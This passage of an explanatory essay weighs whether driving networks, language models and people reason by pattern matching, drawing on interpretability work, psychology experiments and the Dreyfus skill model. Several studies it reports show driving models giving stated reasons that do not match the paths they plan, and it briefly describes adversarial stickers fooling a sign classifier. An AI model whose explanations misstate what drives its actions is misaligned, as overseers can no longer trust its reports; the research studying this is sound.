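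Waymo's practice in simulated traffic should help for the same reason, because a shortcut that fails when the car is in control will reduce the car's rewards. But this practice can only expose shortcuts that fail somewhere in the simulation.

### Stickers on stop signs

In the 2010s the best-known evidence against machine vision came from adversarial images. Researchers could alter a picture too slightly for a person to notice and make a network classify it as something else. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a network classified it as a speed limit sign. Many people took such results to show that networks did not really understand what they recognised.

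Andrew Ilyas and colleagues supported a different reading in 2019. They altered pictures so that a network would misclassify them, labelling a dog as a cat, for example. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures with those wrong labels. The new network classified unaltered pictures quite well. The changes must therefore have contained real information about cats, in patterns that people can't see.

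The second reading is better supported, at least for many of these images. The network still isn't safe, because someone can exploit the patterns. But relying on real regularities that people miss is a different fault from having learned nothing about cats. The stickers fooled a classifier working alone, whereas a Waymo also has a map that may already show the stop sign.

### Networks that keep track of a board

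Some networks build an internal model of the situation their data describe. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could use probes to find a record inside the network of which squares each player held. When they changed this record, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered position. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe alone, because it shows that the network was using the record.

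How accurately a network records the board depends on its training. Vafa and colleagues applied their stricter tests to two of these Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games. Earlier tests had rated them about equally. The network trained on artificial games passed the new tests and played almost perfectly after forced detours, while the championship network failed immediately. As in Manhattan, sensible human behaviour was poor training data on its own, because experts rarely get into odd positions.

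In their 2025 experiments, Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Different positions can have the same legal moves, so telling them apart does little to help a network that only has to predict moves. A network trained to copy drivers might similarly treat a child at the kerb and a lamp post as equivalent if the drivers in its data passed both at the same speed, and this would do no harm until a child stepped out.

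### Three levels of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that evidence from inside networks has made it hard to maintain that language models only match surface statistics. They take understanding to mean grasping how things are connected, and distinguish three levels of it.

Conceptual understanding means connecting the many appearances of one thing. One example comes from Anthropic's researchers, who found a "feature" for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a particular direction in the space of the network's internal numbers. This one became active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its own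 physical form was, the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". This shows that the feature affects what the model does, but ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how much the feature contributes to an ordinary answer.

Understanding the state of the world means connecting concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeping track of those facts as they change. The Othello network clearly does this kind of tracking, because its record of the board changes with every move, and altering that record changes how the network plays.

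Principled understanding means replacing many separate facts with a compact rule that connects them. Evidence that a neural network can do this comes from "grokking", which a researcher discovered after forgetting to stop a training run. For a long time the network appeared only to memorise its examples. Then it abruptly began to solve new ones, and its internal workings became simpler by several measures.

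Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. Its task was addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. A table of all the sums would have 12,769 entries. The network instead represented each number as an angle and combined the angles using identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

which amounts to turning the hand of the clock twice. This mechanism, or "circuit", gives the right answer for sums that never appeared in training. It is hard to call that pattern matching.

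Beckmann and Queloz stress that a language model can use memorised fragments, rough rules of thumb and compact circuits in parallel, and that gaining a better mechanism doesn't remove the worse ones. They do not conclude that models understand as people do. People also use more than one method, as when they know 7 × 8 by heart and can also work it out, so the difference may be one of degree. It still matters for trust, because a correct answer doesn't reveal which mechanism produced it.

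### Do a driving model's reasons cause its actions?

Some recent driving networks, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images, generate an explanation such as "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down", and output a path for the next few seconds. If the explanation guided the path, people could use it to check what the car had understood.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about 50,000 driving scenes and removed one kind of input at a time. The full model scored 92.4 out of 100 in simulated driving over three seconds. A version that received no images and wrote no reasons scored 92.5. A version that kept the images and reasons but lost the text giving the car's speed, recent path and route scored 79.2.

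The researchers also reversed the sideways part of the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every case they inspected, the model still gave correct reasons for turning one way and then planned a turn the other way. As with the brake light, the model followed a misleading cue, in this case the car's recent path. The benchmark is also a poor test of vision, because a blind driver can score 92.5 on it.

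Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the reasons that four existing driving models write affect the paths they then produce. They reversed the meaning of the reasons, for example by replacing "Stop to yield to the pedestrian" with a statement that the way was clear, and let the model continue to its path. For comparison, they also reworded the reasons without changing the meaning, and blanked out the cameras. Reversing the meaning changed the path much less than blanking the cameras did. So the models used what the cameras recorded, but mostly not through their stated reasons. In a further test on three of the models, the researchers erased from the pictures the objects that the models had named as reasons, and again found only a weak connection between what the models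 wrote and what they did.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that some driving models produce the text and the car's path separately from the same visual information, partly because writing out reasons is too slow for real-time driving. Such text may be accurate, but it can't serve as evidence of how the car reached its decision.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether models can tell which things in a scene matter. At a junction, for example, a green light is why the car is moving, a pedestrian on the pavement would matter if she stepped out, and a parked van makes no difference. The best of 13 models, a general-purpose one, answered 70.6 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for guessing. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model built on it, scored 33.7 percentage points lower, so training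 for driving had apparently made the model worse at answering questions about driving.

The researchers also report that the quality of the models' answers was uncorrelated with the accuracy of their paths (r = −0.1). With only 13 models, that figure is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The experiments that alter the reasons directly are much better evidence that the models' words don't reliably match their actions.

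### Pedestrians pasted into the road

These models should have an advantage in rare scenes, since their general training covers far more than driving. *BLUE* (2026) offers modest support for this, reporting a success rate of 59 per cent in simulated scenes such as animal crossings and completely blocked roads, compared with 55 per cent for the model it improves on.

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026), a test with real pictures, produced much worse results. It inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into recorded scenes, in the place where the vehicle had driven half a second to two seconds later. Only the pixels of the object and its shadow changed, so any difference in the planned path had to come from the object. An ordinary object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3 per cent of the front-camera pictures.

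The cars in the test had enough time to stop for a pedestrian two seconds ahead. The fastest were travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, and would cover 22 metres in that time. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, they could stop in 11.1²/(2 × 8) = 7.7 metres. Yet for four of the six models tested, adding the pedestrian raised the share of safe plans by at most 2.1 percentage points. Two of those four were developed from video generators, which researchers hoped would help them predict what happens next. The best result came from Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian, but 62 per cent of its plans were still unsafe. The two Alpamayo models often generated reasons that mentioned the pedestrian, then plans that failed to avoid her.

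The researchers then briefly gave one of the weak models, ReCogDrive, extra training on edited scenes. It learned to brake hard, including in real, unedited scenes and for kinds of object missing from the extra training, and its ordinary driving hardly got worse. They had retrained only the part that turns the network's internal description of a scene into a path, so the description must already have included the pedestrian. The model had not learned to respond to her, presumably because its recordings of normal driving included very few emergency stops.

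### Structure and shortcuts in one network

Before its extra training, ReCogDrive had both a usable record of the pedestrian and a shortcut, which was to carry on much as before. The taxi network trained on random routes was also mixed. It could tell different places apart almost perfectly but recognised the same place only half the time. It makes little sense to ask whether such a network as a whole has a world model or only matches patterns. Beckmann and Queloz suggest asking which mechanism handles a particular task. For a car, that means asking which mechanism makes it brake, and whether the same one would still control braking on an unfamiliar road.

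None of these experiments tested the software that drives a Waymo or a Tesla. The taxi and orbit networks were small, and each did one task. The version of ReCogDrive in the pedestrian test received one picture from a front camera and planned only four seconds of driving, so the test did not include the consequences of a bad plan. Waymo's software also uses lidar and radar, trains in simulated traffic, and has a checking layer that should block any path through a pedestrian. Commercial systems probably have fewer of these shortcuts, but they could have others, such as relying on a quirk of the simulator, and nobody outside the companies has been able to look for them.

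## Experiments on people: is human reasoning pattern matching?

Shortcuts in a network count against machines only if people reason in some better way. Some psychologists think people mostly don't. They hold that we usually judge a situation by its resemblance to earlier ones, and that step-by-step reasoning is a small part of thinking or is itself made of such judgements. Experiments support a good deal of this view, but they give much less support to a conclusion people often draw from it, that a machine which matches patterns must understand.

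### Thought as recognition

Howard Margolis, a social scientist at the University of Chicago, made the most general form of the claim that human reasoning is pattern matching in *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* (1987). He wrote that cognition is "built out of sequences of patterned responses to cues". For example, brake lights make a driver think of a queue, which makes the driver think of slowing down. On this view, even a proof is a chain of steps that each look right to someone with the relevant training.

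The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter similarly calls analogy the core of cognition. In *Surfaces and Essences* (2013), written with the psychologist Emmanuel Sander, a two-year-old says she undressed a banana. She has noticed that peel is to fruit roughly as clothes are to a person, and Hofstadter thinks adults do something similar whenever they apply a concept to a new case. Such likenesses can be very abstract, so noticing them is very different from what a network does when it detects a ruler in a photograph.

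The best-known experimental evidence comes from chess. William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three placed only a few correctly, and the master did no better than the others. The master's advantage therefore came from recognising familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembering each group as a unit, or "chunk", rather than simply from having a better memory. Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of chunks.

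The sample was only three players, but other researchers have repeated the main result many times. It is less clear what the result shows about thinking, because remembering a position is not the same as choosing a move. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found in 2003 that grandmasters made more serious mistakes in rapid games than in slow ones. If they chose moves by recognition alone, the extra time would hardly have helped. Players probably use recognition to find moves worth considering, then reject some of them by calculation.

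David Rumelhart and James McClelland (1986) showed that pattern matching can produce behaviour that looks like following a rule, though they didn't show that children learn in the same way. They trained a small network on the past tenses of English verbs, first ten common ones and then 410 more, without giving it the rule "add -ed". The network formed the past tense of many new verbs correctly, and during training it went through a phase of childlike errors such as "comed". Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that this phase came from the sudden change in the training examples, and that the network also made errors no child makes, such as "membled" for "mailed".

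### Logic and its subject matter

What a problem is about makes a large difference to how people reason, which psychologists call a content effect. It would make little difference if people reasoned by abstract rules. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. Many people accept the argument that all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept that all students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. Both arguments have the same form and are invalid, because the readers in the second premise need not include any students. In an experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time.

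The psychologist Peter Wason devised a harder problem in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on its back. The answer is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. Even mathematicians get this kind of problem right less than half the time.

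People do much better if the cards stand for drinkers in a bar, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. They check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, and leave the 25-year-old alone. The logical form is the same, but people are now looking for someone who broke the rule rather than asking whether the rule is true, which may explain some of the improvement. Even so, it is hard to believe that people test "if" statements with the same general procedure whatever the subject.

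Lampinen and colleagues gave new problems of these kinds to people and to several language models of the time, including GPT-3.5. Both did better when the subject matter supported the correct answer. The card task required choosing exactly two of the four cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. People as a whole did not do significantly better than chance, and a cash bonus for good performance made no significant difference. The slowest 15 per cent, who spent more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than the people and made somewhat different errors. For instance, they less often picked the two cards the rule mentions.

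The people and most of the models were also sensitive to whether an argument was valid, so the subject matter did not completely override the logic. After a few worked examples, one model, Chinchilla, went from heavy bias to almost perfect scores on the easiest task. Reasoning that depends partly on logic and partly on familiarity does not fit a system that only follows rules or one that ignores structure.

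### Soup, stew and compass points

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) is the most direct attempt to determine whether people and machines reason the same way. The researchers wrote 433 very short stories about everyday causes and effects instead of using formal logic. Each story had a blank and two possible ways to fill it. They gave 55 stories to each of 142 people, recruited online, and all 433 to 46 language models.

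People chose the official answer 71 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Their accuracy depended heavily on small changes of wording:

| Story | Official answer | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| The soup is on the stove. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets ... | warmer | 85% |
| The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets ... | colder | 31% |
| The soup is on the ... Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder. | table | 95% |
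| Ali is behind the wagon. Ali pushes on the wagon. The wagon ... | moves | 100% |
| Ali is in the wagon. Ali pushes on the wagon. The wagon ... | doesn't move | 25% |
| The box is east of Ali. Ali turns around. The box is ... Ali. | east of | 36% |

About 18 people read each story (142 × 55 ÷ 433), so any single percentage could be off by about 20 points. An error of that size is much too small to explain the difference between 31 and 95 per cent.

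In another set of stories, Studdiford and Lupyan changed only one noun. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79 per cent of people said the coffee would get colder. When stew was on the table instead, fewer than 1 per cent said the stew would. They can't have been guessing, because people who guess are right half the time.

Language models tended to do worse on the stories that people found hard. The closest match to people was a fairly small Google model, Gemma 4 12B, which was right 61 per cent of the time. Across 22 groups of stories, its preference for the right answer had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For stories that differed by one noun, the correlation was only 0.40, so the model accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in human accuracy (0.4² = 0.16).

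Studdiford and Lupyan tested another 70 people and later repeated the stories they had got wrong. The odds of a wrong answer the second time were 3.84 times as high after a wrong answer the first time, and some people wrote explanations defending their mistakes, so these errors were not just lapses of attention. But someone who reads a story in an unintended way will probably read it that way again, so we can't tell from repeated errors whether the reasoning or the reading was at fault.

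### Switching off parts of a network

Nobody can take a human reasoner apart to see which process produced the stew answer, so Studdiford and Lupyan took apart the models that resembled people. The models are transformers, which contain many attention heads, small components that pass information from some words in a text to others. They sorted the heads like this:

1. They took a story in which a painting is north of Ali and wrote three versions that change the answer, for example by putting "south" for "north". They wrote three more that leave the answer alone, for example by putting "mountain" for "painting".
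2. They ran a model on one of the altered stories and recorded the output of a single head.
3. They ran the model on the original story, but replaced that head's output with the recorded one.
4. They measured how far the model's preference had moved:

Δ = LD(original) − LD(original with one head replaced)

LD is the score the model gives the right answer minus the score it gives the wrong one. A head counted as content-sensitive if swaps like "mountain" for "painting" changed its Δ more than swaps like "south" for "north", and as abstraction-sensitive if the reverse was true.

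The models had both content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads, so they did represent the abstract relations. Studdiford and Lupyan then switched heads off by setting their output to zero. Gemma quickly stopped resembling people without its most content-sensitive heads. Switching off the most abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off heads at random. They found the same result on average across 15 models, and concluded that the models generalise as people do because they match patterns.

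Switching off important parts of any network may make its answers worse in general, which would also make them less like people's. Averaged over the 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads did reduce accuracy more than removing random ones. In Gemma, however, accuracy stayed higher after removing content-sensitive heads than after removing random ones, so general damage doesn't fully explain the result there.

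The sorting may also have missed some of the abstract reasoning. A head that connects "painting" with "north" would help work out where the painting is, but both kinds of swap would affect it, so it might not rank high on either list. The researchers also did not switch off the transformers' other layers, which sit between the attention heads. Their experiment is good evidence that content-sensitive heads make these models humanlike, but weaker evidence that abstract structure contributes little.

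### Are the questions fair?

Some of the stories are ambiguous. People generally assume that a storyteller mentions things for a reason, as the philosopher Paul Grice described in the 1970s. A reader who learns that there is stew on the table and that Ali has turned on the stove may conclude that Ali is about to heat the stew. She would be using a model of what Ali wants and what the writer means, but the answer key would count her conclusion as a mistake. Coffee on a table, by contrast, is more likely to be a hot drink that somebody has already poured. An "empty" teapot may well have some tea left in it, so there is reason to expect a wetter table than with an empty jar.

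In these cases the noun is relevant. Anyone with a good causal model of a kitchen would use it, just as they would expect a glass to survive a fall onto carpet more often than onto tiles. Content effects are evidence against a world model only when the content makes no difference to the correct answer.

At least four of the official answers are wrong. If a painting is on Ali's left and someone moves it left, it is still on his left, but the official answer is "right". The 70 per cent of people who answered "left" were therefore correct but were marked wrong. In another story, a man facing south turns 90 degrees to his right, which leaves him facing west, but according to the answer key he is facing the same way as a man who is looking east. Correcting these four answers would raise average human accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point.

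The compass stories are better evidence, because a box to the east stays to the east regardless of Ali's plans or which way Ali faces. People were right 64 per cent of the time when the object was far away, like a city, and 58 per cent when it was near, like a painting. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a city brings to mind a map, while a painting brings to mind a room, where people seldom think in compass directions. If so, "left" and "behind" should be easier with near objects. Studdiford and Lupyan write in their discussion that they were, but in their results people were right 67 per cent of the time with near objects and 75 per cent with distant ones. So the content of a story does affect people's errors about directions, but we don't yet have a good account of why.

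### From networks to brains

Even if the human errors are real and the models make them by matching patterns, people might make them in some other way. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a language model could pick up a human bias by copying mistaken inferences in its human-written training text, whatever process led people to make them. Alternatively, people and models might both have learned to rely on familiar content because it usually leads to the right answer. Comparing their mistakes can't distinguish these explanations, but changing the training text might. For example, researchers could train a model on text without biased arguments and see whether it still shows the bias.

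A network that performs a task also shows only one way to perform it. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) distinguish mechanisms that are sufficient for a task from those that are necessary. Other researchers had suggested that some visual reasoning needs feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones. Funke and colleagues found that feedback might not be necessary, but people might still use it.

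The results for the strongest models in Studdiford and Lupyan's study also count against the view that machines reason as people do. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 87 per cent. Both did much better than people, and resembled them less because they avoided many human mistakes. If shared errors are evidence of a shared method, then avoiding those errors is some evidence of a different method. Studdiford and Lupyan favour the explanation that these models have learned to match patterns better suited to the task, but acknowledge that they could not examine the models' internal workings. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, wrote more about the stories that people found harder. It may have first reached the same wrong answer as people and then corrected it, or those stories may just be harder for people and machines alike.

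### The case for rules and models

The classic argument against pattern matching as a theory of the mind is by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1988). It starts from what they called the systematicity of thought:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. If thoughts have parts, which the mind combines by rules, this is just what we should expect, because the second thought uses the same parts and the same rule.
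3. A network of associations might have the first thought without the second, depending on its training.
4. So a theory based on association alone doesn't explain why human thought is always systematic.

A driver who can think that a lorry is behind a cyclist can also think that the cyclist is behind the lorry, without separate lessons. Studdiford and Lupyan's results don't refute this, because the people who gave wrong answers about a box to the east could evidently understand the sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn were explaining which thoughts people can have, not how often they draw the right conclusion.

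The third step of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is weaker than it was. The clock-addition network, for example, learned a procedure that works for any pair of numbers, so training can produce rule-like structure in a network. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already replied that such a network would merely be the hardware on which the rules run. That is a reasonable thing to say about the brain, but anyone who says it can no longer claim that a trained network can't think systematically.

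Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman (2017) argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that causal models are central to human thinking. They distinguished recognising patterns from building a model that explains what one sees, and argued that people start building models of objects and of other minds in infancy. In one of their examples, someone who has learned a video game can try to get the lowest possible score, or to finish just ahead of a friend, without practising again. A network that has learned only which button goes with which picture would have to start over. Similarly, a driver who is told that her passenger has a broken leg will take the next bend more gently, even if she has never driven anyone with a broken leg.

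This kind of flexibility is hard to explain by resemblance to past cases. People can have it and still make most of the errors in the soup stories, because a person can have a causal model and fail to use it, especially when reading 55 short stories for an online survey.

Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum (2023) argued more broadly in *The Best Game in Town* that much of the mind uses a "language of thought", with separate parts that combine like words in a sentence. One of its features is role-filler independence, which means that "north of" makes the same contribution whether the thing to the north is a city or a painting. They extended this claim beyond slow, careful reasoning, and found evidence for it in perception, in infants and animals, and in quick automatic judgement. Studdiford and Lupyan's compass results are evidence against full independence in quick judgements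 about directions. But the difference between 58 and 64 per cent is fairly small, and could be consistent with the parts being largely independent.

### Competence and performance

Defenders of abstract thought often reply to experimental failures by citing the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) defines competence as the internal knowledge behind an ability and performance as the observable behaviour of a system using it. For example, a tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar of her language. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to both people and machines, arguing that researchers should check whether one faced a superficial obstacle that the other didn't before concluding that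 the two differ deeply.

His own work with Zhenglong Zhou is an example. Machines confidently label some computer-generated images that look like meaningless patterns to people. Zhou and Firestone showed people such images and asked them to guess which label a machine had chosen. People usually guessed better than chance. They had seen some of the same likeness, but they wouldn't call a pattern of stripes a school bus unless asked what it most resembled.

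The soup stories suggest that people have this kind of gap between knowing something and using it. When the question was reversed, 95 per cent knew that soup that gets colder must have been on the table, but only 31 per cent used that knowledge when they had to predict what would happen. Lupyan had earlier found something similar with numbers. People who could state the rule for even numbers sometimes classified 798 as odd, and many who got it right still felt that it was "less even" than 400.

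Studdiford and Lupyan are wary of this defence because the errors were consistent and predictable. But an obstacle that was always present would also produce consistent errors, so predictability doesn't rule out hidden competence. They acknowledge that someone who has just put a painting on the wrong side of Ali can think again and see the mistake, and that their results don't show that people lack abstract causal models. The results are fairly good evidence, but only of what people usually do when they answer quickly.

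The distinction between competence and performance is easy to abuse. If every success shows competence and every failure is a performance error, no experiment could count against the claim that people reason abstractly. To use the distinction fairly, one has to name the obstacle and show that performance improves without it. The same holds for machines. The models that misjudged a transparent bag of popcorn did better once somebody told them that people can see through it, and that improvement deserves the same credit as a person's success with the reversed soup question.

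People often give themselves the benefit of the doubt but deny it to animals and machines. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls one form of this bias "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* explains as scoring animals or machines against an inflated picture of what people can do. For instance, a critic who dismisses a model for failing Wason's card problem should first find out how many people pass it. Comparing machines with measured human performance, rather than an imagined standard, is the most useful part of the reply that "people do it too".

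We also have a good reason to treat people and machines differently. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports Rodney Brooks's point that we can generalise from one skilled performance to others in people but not in machines. We know from long experience of people that a stranger who drives well through a busy junction can almost certainly also follow spoken directions and recognise a joke. If a self-driving car handles the same junction well, we learn very little about what else it can do.

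### Decoys

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, reject comparisons of this sort more thoroughly. They accept that human thought may be a kind of computation, but argue that today's AI systems are "decoys", which look like minds and mislead researchers who study them as if they were. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe the danger as mistaking success at particular tasks for evidence of humanlike thinking.

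Part of the case is a mathematical proof. Imagine an engineer with perfect records of what people do in every kind of situation, who wants a program that behaves like them. The standard is very low. For a situation s, the program A only has to choose something a person might do slightly more often than a random choice would:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set that people might show in situation s, and ε(n) is a small margin that depends on n, the length of the description of the situation. If people might do any of 5 things out of 100, chance is 5 per cent and the program must do a little better. The proof then runs as follows:

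1. Suppose some fast method could always find such a program if one exists.
2. Give it data of which we know only that either a small program predicts them perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than chance.
3. Test the program it finds on fresh data. If it beats chance, we are in the first case, and otherwise in the second.
4. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that telling these cases apart is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows out of all proportion as the problem gets bigger.
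5. So there is no such fast method.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be nothing like a human mind, however impressive it seems. The proof doesn't support so much. It shows that no fast method works for every possible set of data, including sets that somebody has designed to be as hard as possible. Human behaviour is one particular source of data, with a great deal of regularity in it, and it may be far easier to learn. Finding the shortest route through many towns is also intractable in general, yet delivery firms plan good routes every morning. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy published an objection along these lines in 2024.

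Their warning about inference doesn't depend on the proof. Similar behaviour can come from quite different methods, as it did with the orbit networks. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest complain that AI researchers have a history of confusing what they build with theories of the mind, or with minds. The warning applies to Studdiford and Lupyan, although they did more than most to address it by looking inside the models. It applies equally to anyone who sees a car wait for a cyclist and concludes that it had the same thoughts as a courteous driver.

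### What "people do it too" can establish

In arguments about driverless cars, the claim about human thought often appears as a quick reply to the sceptic. Written out, it goes like this:

1. People match patterns.
2. People understand.
3. The car matches patterns.
4. So the car understands.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the first three. People have weight and understand things, but a brick also has weight and understands nothing. The conclusion would follow only if matching patterns were enough for understanding, and no experiment on people could show that it is, because people do many other things as well. The network that judged skin lesions partly by the rulers in the photographs also matched patterns, and it did not understand skin cancer in any of the three senses.

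The reply works against one kind of sceptic, who holds that anything that matches patterns cannot understand. If people match patterns and also understand, that sceptic is wrong. This matters because critics of AI do argue this way, going from "it's only pattern matching" to "so it doesn't understand" without any further argument.

A careful sceptic will stress the word "only" in the claim that a machine is only matching patterns. She can agree that people match patterns most of the time, as experienced drivers do on a familiar road, but add that they can also stop, notice that something is wrong and work it out. Studdiford and Lupyan concede this. She then has to show that the machine can't do the same, and this differs from one machine to another. A language model that writes out its reasoning and corrects a bad first answer seems to do something similar. Experiments on driving networks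 would be needed to find out whether they do too.

The reply also doesn't settle whether the car is conscious. Searle could accept that a person and a car recognise a cyclist by the same computation and still deny that the car consciously understands anything. If understanding means reliable performance, the reply is unnecessary, because we can count crashes. It is most useful if understanding means having a world model, because people's models are patchy too, and a car's model needn't be perfect to count as one.

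Hofstadter's views show how loosely the two claims are connected. He had argued for decades that analogy is the core of human thought, yet in 2022 he called the language model GPT-3 clueless, after it gave serious answers to nonsensical questions, including one about moving the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt. He became much less confident of this the following year because newer models had impressed him, not because he had changed his mind about people.

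"Pattern matching" can also become too broad to be useful. Studdiford and Lupyan define it as relating an input to knowledge "at various levels of abstraction". On a generous reading, that includes Newton's law of gravity, which is a pattern in how things move. The term would then apply to everything that thinks or seems to think, and would not distinguish a chess master from a beginner or a physicist from a lookup table. Calling a car a pattern matcher would be neither a criticism nor an explanation of what it does.

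Their experiments use a narrower and better idea of pattern matching, one that makes a testable prediction. If a system depends on resemblance to familiar cases, changing an irrelevant detail should change its response. Researchers could test both a human driver and a self-driving car this way, by swapping a cyclist's rucksack for a cello case and measuring how much room each leaves when overtaking.

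## Studies of people at the wheel: skill, attention and awareness

People have to think to solve puzzles on a screen, but they can drive for miles while thinking about something else. Studies of drivers suggest that ordinary driving depends mostly on trained perception and well-practised reactions, and needs little deliberate thought. The exceptions, such as working out what a police officer's wave means, take up a small part of most journeys.

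### The driver who "comes to"

In 1968 the philosopher David Armstrong drew attention to an experience many drivers have had. After a long stretch on the road they "come to" and realise that they were not aware of driving the last few miles. The best-known version of his example is about a long-distance truck driver. The argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* explains, goes roughly like this:

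1. The driver followed the road and avoided obstacles.
2. He must have seen them, or he would have crashed.
3. He was not aware of seeing them.
4. So people can see things, and act on what they see, without seeing them consciously.

Armstrong concluded that a perception is conscious only if the person is also aware of having it. The weak point in his argument is the third step, because the driver may have been conscious of the road at the edge of his attention, or fully conscious of it and then forgotten it at once. He would remember nothing in either case. Osborn and Blackmore (2006), in *Toward a Science of Consciousness*, collected drivers' accounts and found that these memory gaps happen mostly to experienced drivers on familiar routes. They questioned whether "skilled action without consciousness" is the right description, and quoted Dennett's view that there are no fixed facts about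 the stream of consciousness apart from particular probes. If he is right, it may make no sense to ask whether the driver was conscious of a bend when nobody asked him at the time.

Forgetting is a much less plausible explanation in some cases of brain injury. A patient known as D.F. does no better than chance when judging which way a slot is turned, but she can post a letter through it almost normally. Posting a letter is far simpler than driving, so her case doesn't show that unconscious vision could guide a whole journey.

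Competent driving is weak evidence of consciousness in a machine or a person, whoever is right about the truck driver. If Armstrong is right, people can drive well without consciously seeing the road. If his critics are right, the driver saw it consciously, but nobody watching the truck could have known. We are sure that he is a conscious being, but for reasons that have little to do with his steering. The example doesn't show that something with no consciousness at all could drive, because he was awake and presumably thinking about something.

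### From rules to intuition

Stuart Dreyfus, an applied mathematician, and his brother Hubert, a philosopher and a prominent critic of AI, gave an influential account of how people reach this stage. They set it out for the US Air Force in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980). A later summary, *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004), has a driver at every stage:

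| Stage | What the driver does |
|---|---|
| Novice | Changes to second gear when the speedometer reads 10 |
| Advanced beginner | Changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing, and down when it sounds as if it is straining |
| Competent | On a curved exit ramp, considers the speed, the surface and the hurry, decides the car is going too fast, then works out how to slow it |
| Proficient | Feels at once that the car is going too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake or ease off |
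| Expert | Lifts a foot off the accelerator and brakes by the right amount, without comparing alternatives |

The novice driver's rule fails on a hill, where following it stalls the car. No list of features captures the sound of a straining engine, so the learner has to learn it from examples. Later, the learner meets more kinds of situation than anyone could name. Dreyfus writes that with enough experience, the brain divides situations into ever finer classes, each with its own response.

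This counts against AI built from explicit rules, which Hubert Dreyfus criticized for decades. If experts don't follow rules, writing down rules won't reproduce their skill. The car industry's move from hand-written rules to trained networks mostly supports his view. But the same account weakens a common objection to those networks, that they respond to types of situation without reasoning. Stuart Dreyfus describes human experts in nearly the same terms, writing that an expert normally "does not even think".

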